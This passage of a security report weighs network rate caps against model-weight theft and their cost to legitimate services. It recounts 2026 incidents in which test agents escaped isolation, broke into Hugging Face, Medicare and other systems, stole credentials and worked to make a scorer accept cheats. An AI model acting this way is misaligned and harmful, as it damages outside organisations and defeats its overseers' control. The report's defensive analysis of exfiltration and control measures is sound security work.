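Small files can also leave through channels meant for publishing. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that a misconfigured system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public in March 2026. Five days later, the company accidentally included source code for Claude Code, its coding agent, in a routine software update. A review of each release's contents could have caught the second leak, but a rate cap would have let the update through like any other.

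### The agent incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes any theft of model weights in these incidents, so the incidents don't test whether a cap protects weights. They do show what agents took when something other than weights was useful to them, and how long the companies took to notice.

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour, and report on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026),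 about 1,200 agents took part in unauthorised communication, and they worked for days to make the test's scorer accept cheats. For that they needed information about the test and its answers, which takes up little space.

OpenAI reports that the agents took production credentials, four private code repositories, the 16 MB archive and the 731 MB file, but it doesn't give the total size of the data taken. One entry in its timeline describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud systems, also without giving a size.

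Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. The agents accessed five datasets with solutions to security tests and read an internal database, but network logs ruled out bulk extraction. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's entry, which concerns encrypted data from an internal bot and the history of its code.

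A cap on outbound volume at OpenAI's boundary would almost certainly not have changed the outcome, because much of the stolen data was entering OpenAI's network, not leaving it. The agents copied the 731 MB file to an outside cloud service and then into OpenAI's research environment. At Hugging Face's boundary, a cap would have had to stop a 731 MB download from a company whose business is distributing large files. It might have slowed the "large-scale" transfer, but nobody can judge that without knowing the size.

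Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the service where OpenAI stored them. At 1 kB each, these would total less than 1 MB and could leave in under a second at 10 Mbit/s. OpenAI found that a signing key, which is used to prove that a login is genuine, had reached an outside site during an earlier run.

In June, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to the responsible government agency. The agent read portions of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The email doesn't include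 the volume of data taken. The stolen data again entered OpenAI's network, so a cap on outgoing data there would have applied only to the agent's requests, which were probably tiny. Fixing the portal's flaw or restricting the agent to approved sites would have prevented the breach.

In the smallest case, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent sent a query to an outside chatbot from a training run, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India. Even a query containing a whole book would take about half a second to send at 10 Mbit/s, so only a block on the destination could have stopped the query.

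After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its own Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test machines were connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude gained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Through the package, it obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into that company's systems. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

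Anthropic published no data volumes for any of these, but several hundred database rows would usually fit in a megabyte. A volume cap also wouldn't have limited downloads of the package, because Claude had to upload it only once and a public registry then distributed the copies from its own servers. A limit on the number of different destinations would probably have been more useful than a limit on bytes, at least against the scan of 9,000 targets. Anthropic's list of missing safeguards includes checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs in real time.

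### How long the incidents went unnoticed

These cases also give some evidence about response time, which determines how well a cap protects weights. The agents in the Hugging Face case reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI began to contain them 12 days later, on 20 July. Its staff had investigated related activity on 27 June and 5 July without recognising how serious it was. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and it identified them on 24 July.

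The victims were not reliably faster at detecting intrusions. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but Cyprus Mail reports that Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said government systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything.

At 10 Mbit/s, 1.3 TB could leave in 12 days and 5.8 TB in 54 days. A 3 TB model compressed sixteenfold takes up about 190 GB, so a thief with the whole connection could have taken it within either delay. A thief who could use only 1 percent of the traffic would have needed about 174 days, longer than either delay.

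The comparison is probably too pessimistic for an open theft of weights. These agents moved little data, so an alarm based on volume had little to detect. A thief who filled the connection for two days would be much easier to notice. Companies may also watch the machines that hold their weights more closely than they watch their test environments. Still, an operator that assumes its staff will respond within hours should have evidence that they can.

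### Harm without bulk data

An agent can attack another system with very little outgoing traffic, because commands are short. noze puts the Hugging Face break-in at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. If each action needed 10 kB of outgoing data, the attack would have sent 176 MB, an average of less than 4 kbit/s, which is slow enough for an old dial-up modem.

Allowlists, credentials with narrow permissions, and checks on risky actions before they happen address harms that a rate limit can't stop. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked without this reviewer, but in preliminary experiments with records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

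Intruders who can't take a model out of the datacenter may still be able to run it there. They would only need to send out its answers, and a 10 Mbit/s cap allows 54 billion tokens a day at two bytes per token. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt considers this much less bad than theft of the weights but thinks it could still cause huge problems. He guesses that operators could make it hard for intruders to keep using the model without eventually getting caught. One way is to match all work on the datacenter's AI processors to an authorised user or job and investigate any work that doesn't match.

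The same intruder could try to train a smaller copy of the model inside the datacenter and steal that. A 100 GB copy would take 22 hours to send, compared with 28 days for the full model. Greenblatt doubts this is practical, because the training would occupy many processors for some time and would be hard to hide. The intruder would also have to set up a training run, which might be no easier than training a model elsewhere unless processors had become extremely scarce.

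Customers can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This technique is called distillation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 GB of plain text, about 1/750 the size of a 3 TB model. The imitation may well be weaker than the original. A rate limit can't prevent distillation without also cutting off customers, because the answers are the service itself. The developer instead has to limit how many answers each customer can collect and look for groups of accounts that seem to be gathering training data.

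A rate limit on the network can't stop someone from carrying data out on physical media. A 3 TB drive fits in a pocket, and someone who walks out with one in ten minutes moves data at 40 Gbit/s, 4,000 times the cap in the table. The main defence is to search people at the exit. The Redwood Research post suggests a building with a single entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Greenblatt expects that staff would seldom need to go in, which would keep the cost manageable.

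Scanners would still miss some things. Greenblatt mentions storage devices without metal, thieves who drill through the walls, and a small robot hidden in the building during construction. Encrypting the drives would make a stolen one useless to anyone without the key, but the weights have to be readable somewhere for the model to run.

### What the defender still gains

A rate limit does not stop physical theft, but Greenblatt writes that "forcing physical attacks seems like a big win". A thief in another country can attack a network many times at little personal risk. To steal a storage drive, the thief has to travel or recruit someone with access, and a failed attempt may end in arrest.

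Forcing a thief to settle for small files can also help, because the owner can make some of them worthless. A company can cancel a stolen password or key and issue a new one, but it can't cancel a stolen copy of a model. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials that its agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

This argument doesn't apply to every asset at the top of the table. A research idea stays known once someone has read it, and customers can't change their medical histories. A cap doesn't make the loss of these assets any less harmful, so they have to be protected by limiting who can read them.

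A stolen key can also lead to a bigger theft. The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If one of those secrets had given access to a rate limiter's settings, a theft that took less than a second could have let an agent remove the cap protecting the weights. OpenAI is now adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

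## What do limits cost legitimate workloads?

A cap low enough to protect model weights is already tight for a large text service, and text is among the smallest kinds of data a datacenter sends. A video generation service may need tens of thousands of times as much outbound capacity. Companies also copy models between sites, and sometimes train one model at several sites, so the weights themselves have to leave the datacenter.

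### Text, images, speech and video

Brown and colleagues estimated how much data an AI service sends to an average user under four patterns of use. The first pattern is ten pages of text a day, and the next three successively add one 1.5 MB image, 30 minutes of speech at a common MP3 rate, and 30 minutes of high-definition video at 5 Mbit/s. These amounts are assumed, and the researchers describe the video pattern as a hypothetical future one. The table applies the estimates to the 100 million daily users in their scenario. The last column shows how quickly a 3 TB model could leave the datacenter at the resulting average rate.

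| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Average rate, whole service | Time to send 3 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kB | 0.28 Gbit/s | 24 hours |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 14 Gbit/s | 28 minutes |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 281 Gbit/s | 85 seconds |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 10,700 Gbit/s | 2 seconds |

One image a day raises the required rate about 50-fold, and half an hour of video raises it about 38,500-fold. If the video service were spread over ten sites, each would still send more than 1,000 Gbit/s, enough to transfer the model out in 22 seconds.

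Sending users speech or video also helps a thief who hides data in the output. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, stealing the compressed weights through text alone takes 188 days. By the same formula, it takes about four and a half hours once users also receive speech, and seven minutes once they receive video. The formula assumes that a thief can use 10 percent of the output in every format, though Brown and colleagues think hiding data may work better in images, audio and video.

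They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the servers that send finished media to users. The language model could pass a script over a tightly capped internal link to a server that turns it into speech. At 150 words a minute, half an hour of speech is about 27 kB of text, compared with 29 MB as an MP3, so the internal cap could be about a thousand times lower than the cap on data leaving the datacenter. The lower cap protects only the language model. The speech model's weights are still behind the higher cap, and the arrangement doesn't work for a model that generates audio or video directly.

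### Coding agents, logs and backups

How much data a coding agent sends usually depends more on what it uploads than on how much text it writes. Pushing a change to a code repository normally sends only the new material, which may be a few kilobytes. A container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, can take up several gigabytes. An agent that uploaded a 5 GB image after each of 20 builds in a day would send 100 GB, nearly all that a 10 Mbit/s cap allows the whole site.

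Most of that traffic may be avoidable. Container registries usually store images in layers and accept only the layers that have changed. If each build changed 50 MB, the same agent would send 1 GB a day. The informal survey of about 20 AI safety researchers mentioned earlier put their combined use of models and coding agents at 0.7 GB a day, so some teams need to send very little data.

Each log entry is small, but machines write them continuously. If 1,000 machines each write 1 MB of logs a minute and send them to an outside monitoring company, together they send 1.4 TB a day. The operator can avoid this traffic by storing and searching the logs inside the datacenter.

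Backups are harder to keep inside, because a company wants a copy that would survive a fire at the site. At 100 Mbit/s, a first backup of 50 TB takes 46 days. If 1 percent of the data changes each day, the nightly update is 500 GB and takes 11 hours. Companies usually encrypt their backups, so an inspector at the boundary can't tell whether a backup contains business records or model weights. A thief who controlled the backup software could use almost all of this traffic to carry stolen data.

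Thiergart and colleagues recommend placing systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the capped link. But their draft allows only tested and cryptographically signed code to run inside the enclave, which would rule out an agent that continually writes and runs new programs. The draft therefore places experiments run by AI models outside the enclave, where they must reach the protected model through the capped link.

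### How a cap causes delays and failures

A 50 GB upload takes 400 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, 67 minutes at 100 Mbit/s and 11 hours at 10 Mbit/s. A developer can take a short break during a 400-second upload and plan around a 67-minute one, but at 10 Mbit/s they have to wait until the next day to test a change.

These times assume that nobody else is sending. When several senders share a capped link, a simple textbook model gives the average time that a file waits before its own transfer begins:

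waiting time = sending time × load / (1 − load)

The load is the share of the link's capacity in use. The model assumes that files arrive at random and vary in size. If the average file is 1 MB and the cap is 100 Mbit/s, sending takes 0.08 seconds. The average wait before sending starts is also 0.08 seconds at 50 percent load, but it rises to 0.7 seconds at 90 percent and 8 seconds at 99 percent. A cap just above average demand can therefore make a service very slow, even though the link can carry all the data. Real traffic often comes in bursts, which makes the waits longer.

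Rate limits delay small messages most when they queue behind large ones. If a limiter is holding 125 MB of an agent's upload on a 100 Mbit/s link, a chat answer that joins the same queue waits ten seconds, even though sending it takes less than a thousandth of a second. Putting customers' answers in a separate queue solves this, as long as the answers alone don't fill the link.

When the queue is full, the limiter drops packets, and a program that makes too little progress may give up. Many programs also set a maximum time for the whole upload. If that timeout is 60 minutes, the 67-minute upload can never finish. Each attempt sends 45 GB before it fails, so five attempts take five hours and send 225 GB without completing the upload. Under a shared quota of 108 GB a day, the third attempt would use up the allowance and stop everyone else's uploads too.

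Programs can avoid most of this waste by uploading files in pieces, so they can resume from the last complete piece, and by waiting longer after each failure. Adding some random variation to the wait keeps thousands of agents from all retrying at the same moment.

Ordinary upload software follows a fixed routine when a transfer stalls, but an agent may improvise. It might sensibly compress the file or leave out unneeded parts. It might also start several copies of the upload at once, or split the file and send the pieces through different services. An agent could do all this just to finish its task, but to a security team it would look very much like an attempt to evade the limit.

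A limiter that silently drops packets makes such workarounds more likely, because the agent can't easily tell a deliberate limit from a broken connection. An operator can instead route uploads through a gateway that returns a clear error message with the remaining allowance, when more becomes available, and how to request approval for a larger transfer.

### Copying a model to another site

A company that serves its models from several datacenters must send each new version to all of them. Sending a 1 TB model to one other site every day takes an average of 93 Mbit/s. A thief who took control of that allowance could steal the uncompressed weights in a day, or in 90 minutes if they were first compressed 16-fold.

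No rate limit resolves this conflict, because the legitimate transfer and the theft contain the same data and differ only in who authorized them and where the data goes. Sending a new version once a week would lower the average rate to 13 Mbit/s, but at that rate a thief could still take the compressed copy in about ten and a half hours.

The operator could use a dedicated encrypted line for model transfers and apply the low cap to everything else. The line and the site at the other end would then both need protection. Thiergart and colleagues' draft doesn't permit such a line between weight enclaves and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer that exceeds the enclave's cap.

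Physical delivery can be fast. A courier who takes six hours to deliver a 1 TB drive averages 370 Mbit/s. The main costs are staff, guards and the procedures for loading and unloading drives. Regular deliveries also give a dishonest employee a plausible reason to carry a drive out of the building, so exit searches have to distinguish approved drives from others.

### Training one model at several sites

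Training across sites creates even more traffic, because the sites have to keep exchanging data for weeks or months. In the standard method, called data parallelism, each site trains a copy of the model on different text. After every training step, the sites average the changes each one calculated. A step may take only a few seconds, and each site's changes contain about as much data as the model itself.

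Newer methods, based on one called DiLoCo, let each site train alone for many steps before it shares its results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google that divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one per step. The sites keep training while the data travels, and a slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others.

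The table shows the simulated bandwidth, in Gbit/s, that a model with 5 billion parameters would need for its processors to spend 90 percent of their time calculating.

| Sites and length of a step | Exchange after every step | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites, 1 second | 104 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 2 sites, 5 seconds | 21 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 8 sites, 1 second | 183 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
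| 8 sites, 5 seconds | 37 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The simulation may somewhat underestimate the bandwidth needed. With one-second steps, sending all 5 billion numbers at 16 bits each once every 24 steps would take about 3 Gbit/s, compared with 1.7 Gbit/s in the table. Either figure is a large saving over the standard method.

The lower traffic barely affected the model's text scores. After training on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests with Decoupled DiLoCo and 70.1 with the standard method. Compressing the exchanged changes from 16 to 4 bits made almost no difference to a smaller model's text scores, though its average on image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4. At 2 bits, that model's error on held-out data rose by 32 percent.

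Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model using equipment in four regions of the United States. Decoupled DiLoCo ran about as fast as it did within one datacenter, while the standard method ran more than 10 to 20 times slower. They acknowledge the comparison is somewhat contrived, because they used only the minimum available bandwidth, and a company planning a large run would reserve more.

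Other researchers have imposed bandwidth limits to measure the effect. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes. Under a limit of 300 Mbit/s, it matched DiLoCo's final result about two hours sooner. *SPICE* (2026) tested another method, which sends about 3 percent of a model's numbers at a time, on eight processors in one machine with each processor's links capped. The method trained faster than the alternatives at every cap tested, but the larger of the two models tested had only 551 million parameters.

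The savings also hold for a much larger model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. In each round, up to 20 participants with at least eight processors each trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. The processors were therefore calculating about 94.5 percent of the time. The model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several tests and worse on others. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this doesn't show that the method would work for a leading model today.

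Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That comes to about 2 GB per round, or about 12 Mbit/s averaged over the whole round. Lidin and colleagues give an upload speed of 110 Mbit/s, but sending 2 GB at that speed takes more than two minutes, which doesn't fit with a 70-second exchange, so the volume is a better guide than the link speed.

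This is low enough to fit under some of the caps that might protect a frontier model, but the model it trains is also much smaller. At 16 bits per parameter, the 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 GB, and each participant sent about 134 GB a day. If a thief took over one participant's allowance, the time needed to steal the weights would be

time between exchanges × compressed size of the weights / size of one exchange

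With 21 minutes between exchanges and the weights compressed 16-fold to 9 GB, stealing them takes about an hour and a half. A larger model doesn't take much longer to steal because, as *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* points out, the exchanges grow along with the weights. A cap on text output protects larger models better, but a cap loose enough for this kind of training does so only if each round also takes longer.

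Sending less data could help legitimate training runs work within the limits. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports using up to 3,000 times less communication than the standard method. Lidin and colleagues later cut traffic about 4,400-fold by exchanging results once every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cautions that most research on DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, tests how well the model predicts text, with much less attention to how it performs on real tasks after further training.

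Even with perfect compression, each site in these designs would hold a complete copy of the model. *Agora* (2026) avoids this by giving each participant only one section of the model. In a 40-day run with 330 machines, it reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional datacenter. A company could split a model across its sites in the same way so that a break-in at one site would expose only part of it, but the same training would take considerably more computing power.

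Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under their cap, or may require very different methods. They offer one speculative example, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) exchange updates once a day on physical media. Lidin and colleagues' run went at about 2,000 steps a day, and they say that waiting even 100 steps between exchanges made an earlier model worse. Reinforcement learning may tolerate longer gaps, because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, but Thiergart and colleagues' draft leaves this open.

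### Headroom and exceptions

A service needs spare capacity, or headroom, for busy times, but a thief can use it too. The amount of headroom depends on how the operator sets the cap.

A site might send 150 Mbit/s during the 12 hours of day and 50 Mbit/s during the 12 hours of night. A fixed cap of 180 Mbit/s would be 20 percent above its daytime traffic, but at night it would leave 130 Mbit/s unused, enough for a thief to send a 3 TB model, compressed 16-fold, in just over three hours. If the cap instead stayed 20 percent above demand at all times, the unused capacity would be 30 Mbit/s by day and 10 Mbit/s at night, and the same theft would take about 18 hours.

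A cap that follows demand is safe only if a thief can't influence the measure of demand. If the operator sets each day's cap 20 percent above the previous day's traffic, a thief who fills the headroom every day will double the cap in four days and raise it tenfold in 13. An operator could base the cap on the number of paying customers' requests instead, with a fixed maximum that no software can change. An unexpected surge of real customers would then hit the cap, and someone would have to decide whether to raise it.

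Approved exceptions work better when the peaks come from a few large, planned transfers. A site might normally send 20 Mbit/s but also send a 3 TB model to another site once a week, to arrive within a day. A fixed cap would have to be about 300 Mbit/s, and on the other six days a thief could use the spare capacity to take the compressed model in an hour and a half. If staff approved the weekly transfer separately, the everyday cap could be 25 Mbit/s, and the same theft would take three and a half days.

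An approval should specify the file, its size, its destination and an expiry time, so that the limiter can close the exception once the transfer is complete. It also needs a second person's consent, since an attacker who compromised one account could otherwise use it to approve their own theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar procedure for employees who need access to model weights. They have to give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the permission expires automatically.

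Exceptions tend to accumulate, because removing one can break something while leaving it in place causes no visible trouble. A site with a 10 Mbit/s cap and 30 forgotten exceptions of 5 Mbit/s each has an actual limit of 160 Mbit/s. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining work, though it was referring to all its security controls, not only its limits on outgoing data. Frequent exceptions also weaken review, because someone who approves a model transfer every day may stop checking the details and miss a false request.

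### False alarms

Alarms on unusual traffic allow a somewhat higher cap, because staff can intervene before a theft finishes. The alarms also create work and can interrupt paying customers. If a monitor checks 10,000 tenants a day and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, it raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. Even if one real theft occurred every year, more than 99.9 percent of the alarms would be false.

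If each alarm blocks a customer for an hour while someone investigates, ten customers lose an hour of service every day. Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions but let a careful thief take more data without setting off an alarm. Choosing a threshold may be especially difficult for AI services because, as Brown and colleagues note, their use of computing resources varies so much that normal fluctuations could hide an attack.

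Slowing a suspicious transfer is often a better first response than blocking it. A limit of 1 Mbit/s lets at most 450 MB leave during an hour's investigation, and a legitimate customer's upload slows down instead of failing, as long as the software doesn't time out.

An operator can reduce false alarms by learning what its systems normally send, which it also needs to know to set a cap. Anthropic reported that introducing its limits forced it to understand and control how data left its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, though it gave no figures. Mapping the traffic can also leave more room under the cap for legitimate work, since the operator may find an obsolete backup job or a duplicate log feed that it can switch off.

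## Can legitimate output be made smaller?

An operator can lower a cap without turning customers away if it can deliver the same service in fewer bits. Much of the text a model writes doesn't have to leave the datacenter, and a compression method that uses a second, weaker model can shrink the rest roughly tenfold without changing a word.

### Output that can stay inside

The simplest way to reduce output is to send only what the customer needs. Greenblatt suggested in the Redwood Research post that a model's reasoning text could stay in the datacenter unless a monitoring AI flags it for review. If a 500-token answer follows 4,500 tokens of reasoning, this cuts the output by 90 percent. Some services have a model write several drafts and pick the best, and the rejected drafts can stay inside too. Companies that hide reasoning from users have already made part of this reduction.

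Agents produce even more material that nobody outside needs, such as search results, test logs and half-finished programs. An agent that runs 30 tests with a 2 MB log each and then submits a 20 kB change could send only the change instead of 60 MB of logs. A later request may refer to one of those logs, so the datacenter has to store them and give each an ID that the customer can cite.

Greenblatt would also move heavy users next to the model. A developer's own researchers could work on servers in a middle zone, with one cap between the model and those servers and another between the servers and the outside world. Much research data never needs to leave the local network, and the developer could subsidise outside customers who work the same way. The inner cap can be fairly loose because a thief who gathered the weights in the middle zone would still have to get them past the outer cap.

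### Two copies of a weaker model

For text that does have to leave, Greenblatt proposed splitting the service into two zones. The strong model runs only in the inner zone, and a weaker model runs in both. An answer then travels as follows:

1. The outer zone receives a customer's request, gives it an ID and passes it to the inner zone, along with a random seed if the model's settings call for random choices.
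2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner copy of the weaker model goes through the answer and predicts each token from the ones before it. An encoder records only the information needed to correct those predictions.
4. The inner zone sends this record and the ID over the capped link.
5. The outer copy of the weaker model makes the same predictions, uses the record to pick the right token each time, and sends the rebuilt text to the customer.

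The inner zone never has to send the request back, because the outer zone already has it. Only the link between the zones needs the tight cap, so the customer still receives text at full size.

A thief who breaks into the outer zone can take the weaker model, so it has to be one whose theft the developer can accept. It could be a public model or one of the developer's old models. Greenblatt's example used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the weaker model and GPT-5 as the strong one. The developer can train the weaker model to imitate the strong one, and train the strong one to tend toward short answers and wording that the weaker model predicts easily.

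The seed gives both zones the same random numbers, which might also make some of the strong model's random choices predictable. Greenblatt was unsure which coding method would exploit this best. If the operator also verifies answers, it must still keep the seed off the server that runs the strong model.

### How arithmetic coding works

The encoder in step 3 uses arithmetic coding, which turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. It starts with the full range and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. It keeps the actual token's share, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. Any number inside the final range identifies the text, and the wider the range, the fewer digits that number needs.

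A token that the weaker model predicted with probability p costs

bits = −log₂ p

A token predicted at probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one predicted at 15/16 takes about 0.09 bits. If the first token of an answer has probability 1/2 and the next two have 15/16 each, the range shrinks from 1 to 0.5, then 0.469, then 0.439, and the three tokens together take about 1.19 bits. A token predicted at 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, about as many as 107 tokens predicted at 15/16.

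A token can take up less than one bit because the encoder rounds only the total. *Information Capacity* (2025) gives the length of the final code as the sum of the bits needed for each token, rounded up, plus one bit. A run of 100 tokens, each predicted with probability 15/16, therefore takes 11 bits, compared with at least 100 if every token had its own code.

Better predictions make compressed files smaller. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (Armstrong et al., 2026) illustrates this with the word "Paris". A language model that takes the context into account assigns the word a wider range than a simple statistical model does, so the word takes fewer bits to encode.

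### How far real text shrinks

Fabien Roger ran an early test for Greenblatt's 2024 post using Pythia, a family of small open models. He trained a larger model on a set of instructions and answers, then trained a smaller one to imitate it and measured how well it predicted the larger model's text. Using these predictions, the text could be compressed to less than 1 bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew, but reaching 0.1 bits, the figure in Greenblatt's estimate for GPT-6, looked unlikely without further measures. The test was also fairly easy because the larger model always chose its most likely token.

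*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (April 2026) includes a harder test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The weaker model was Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. On its own, it compressed the chats to 0.18 of their original size, counting each original token as about 15 bits. By the same measure, the standard program gzip compressed them only to 0.77, though it does better on raw text.

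The researchers then sorted the conversations by topic and trained a LoRA adapter for each of ten topics, including code, fiction and business. With the right adapter, the ratio fell from 0.18 to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token. A real service has to choose the adapter before it has the answer, so the researchers also tested a program that chose from the customer's prompt alone. It picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time, but the ratio rose to just 0.10 because even a wrong adapter had learned something about how chatbots write.

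On a second set of conversations, the ratio fell similarly, from 0.17 to 0.10. On Wikipedia articles, which contain more names, dates and facts, adapters lowered it only from 0.176 to 0.148. A developer might get lower ratios than any of these by training the weaker model on answers from the developer's own strong model, which the researchers did not try.

At a compression ratio of 0.10, a site that sends 400 GB to 2 TB of text a day would send 40 to 200 GB. The earlier limit for a 3 TB model was about 94 GB a day, assuming that staff need two days to stop an open theft. Compression could therefore bring a site at the low end under the limit, but not one at the high end. The limit already allows for sixteenfold compression of the weights, compared with tenfold for the text.

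Compression does much less against a thief who hides data in normal-looking answers, because it removes the predictable part of the text, which couldn't carry hidden data anyway. Brown and colleagues allowed a thief 10 percent of uncompressed output, or 1.6 bits per token, which is slightly more than a whole token takes up after compression.

A thief who controls the inner zone could replace the compressed record with encrypted pieces of the weights. Encrypted data looks random, and an arithmetic decoder turns random bits into fluent text about as good as what the weaker model writes by itself, so the customer would get a mediocre answer instead of gibberish. Recomputing a sample of answers should expose this. An operator would therefore want both compression, to guard against open theft at full speed, and verification, to guard against hidden theft.

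### Shorter answers

Lossless compression preserves the strong model's exact words, which customers seldom need. The same researchers had Claude Opus solve competition maths problems, then asked it to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. Mistral-7B compressed the original solutions to 0.073 of their size and the rewrites to 0.039 of the originals' size. Generating ten rewrites of each solution and keeping the most compressible one lowered the second ratio to 0.034.

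The rewrites are denser, so they compress less well. In an example with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, a 2,100-character solution compressed to 5.3 percent of its original size, and a 590-character rewrite compressed to 9.5 percent. The compressed size still fell by about half because the rewrite was much shorter.

Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. But the researchers checked whether an AI could recover the right answer from the short version, not whether a person could follow it. Someone who asked for an explanation may need the steps the rewrite left out. The researchers also warn that selecting for compressibility could disadvantage text that is long for good reasons, such as teaching material or writing in some languages.

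### Ten yes-or-no questions

The paper takes its title from a result that replaces the answer with ten bits. Haiku drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it interpreted a phrase correctly. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The inner zone runs its own copy of Haiku, which produces the same draft and questions, so only Opus's ten answers must cross the link. A typical Opus solution to a problem from AIME, a US maths competition, would take about 18,000 bits uncompressed.

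The headline figures cover only problems that Haiku got wrong and a larger model got right. After the exchange, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. In a control, Haiku answered its own questions, so no information came from Opus. The table compares the exchange with this control.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved when Haiku answers | Solved when Opus answers |
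|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

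Most of the improvement came from giving Haiku a structured second attempt. Opus's answers added about two percentage points on average, but on AIME they were associated with a worse result. The 72 percent figure is based on 12 problems. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus answered yes to every question.

Opus may also have seen the correct answer to each problem, which no real service could provide. According to the paper's main text, it did, but an appendix describes Opus as working from its own solution. A separate test withheld the correct answers and included problems that no model had solved. In that test, Haiku succeeded on 22.0 percent of problems with Opus's help and 21.9 percent without it. The test also added an automatic judge that often ended the exchange after five questions, so the missing answers may not explain the whole drop. With a different judge, the figures were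 22.6 and 20.8 percent.

Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought small and inconsistent gains. Haiku often failed because it asked about the wrong things, such as whether to add type hints when its program had an unrelated bug. Letting Opus write the questions raised the score on MBPP to 51.5 percent, but this simulated a better small model and was not a design for a service.

With this method, customers would mostly get the small model's work. Haiku alone solved 58 percent of the AIME problems and Opus solved 94 percent. Of the 34 problems in the table, ten bits from Opus let Haiku solve two or three that it had failed alone. Nobody has tested the method on advice, creative writing or other requests without a single right answer.

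The researchers suggest that the service try the questions first, falling back to a short rewrite and then to lossless compression. If the questions worked for 30 percent of difficult requests, traffic for those requests would fall by about 30 percent, not a thousandfold. Easy requests could go straight to the small model anyway. The service would also need to detect when the questions had failed, and the judge in the experiments was poor at this. On algebra, it accepted 99 percent of the revised answers after the first five questions, although only 36 percent were right.

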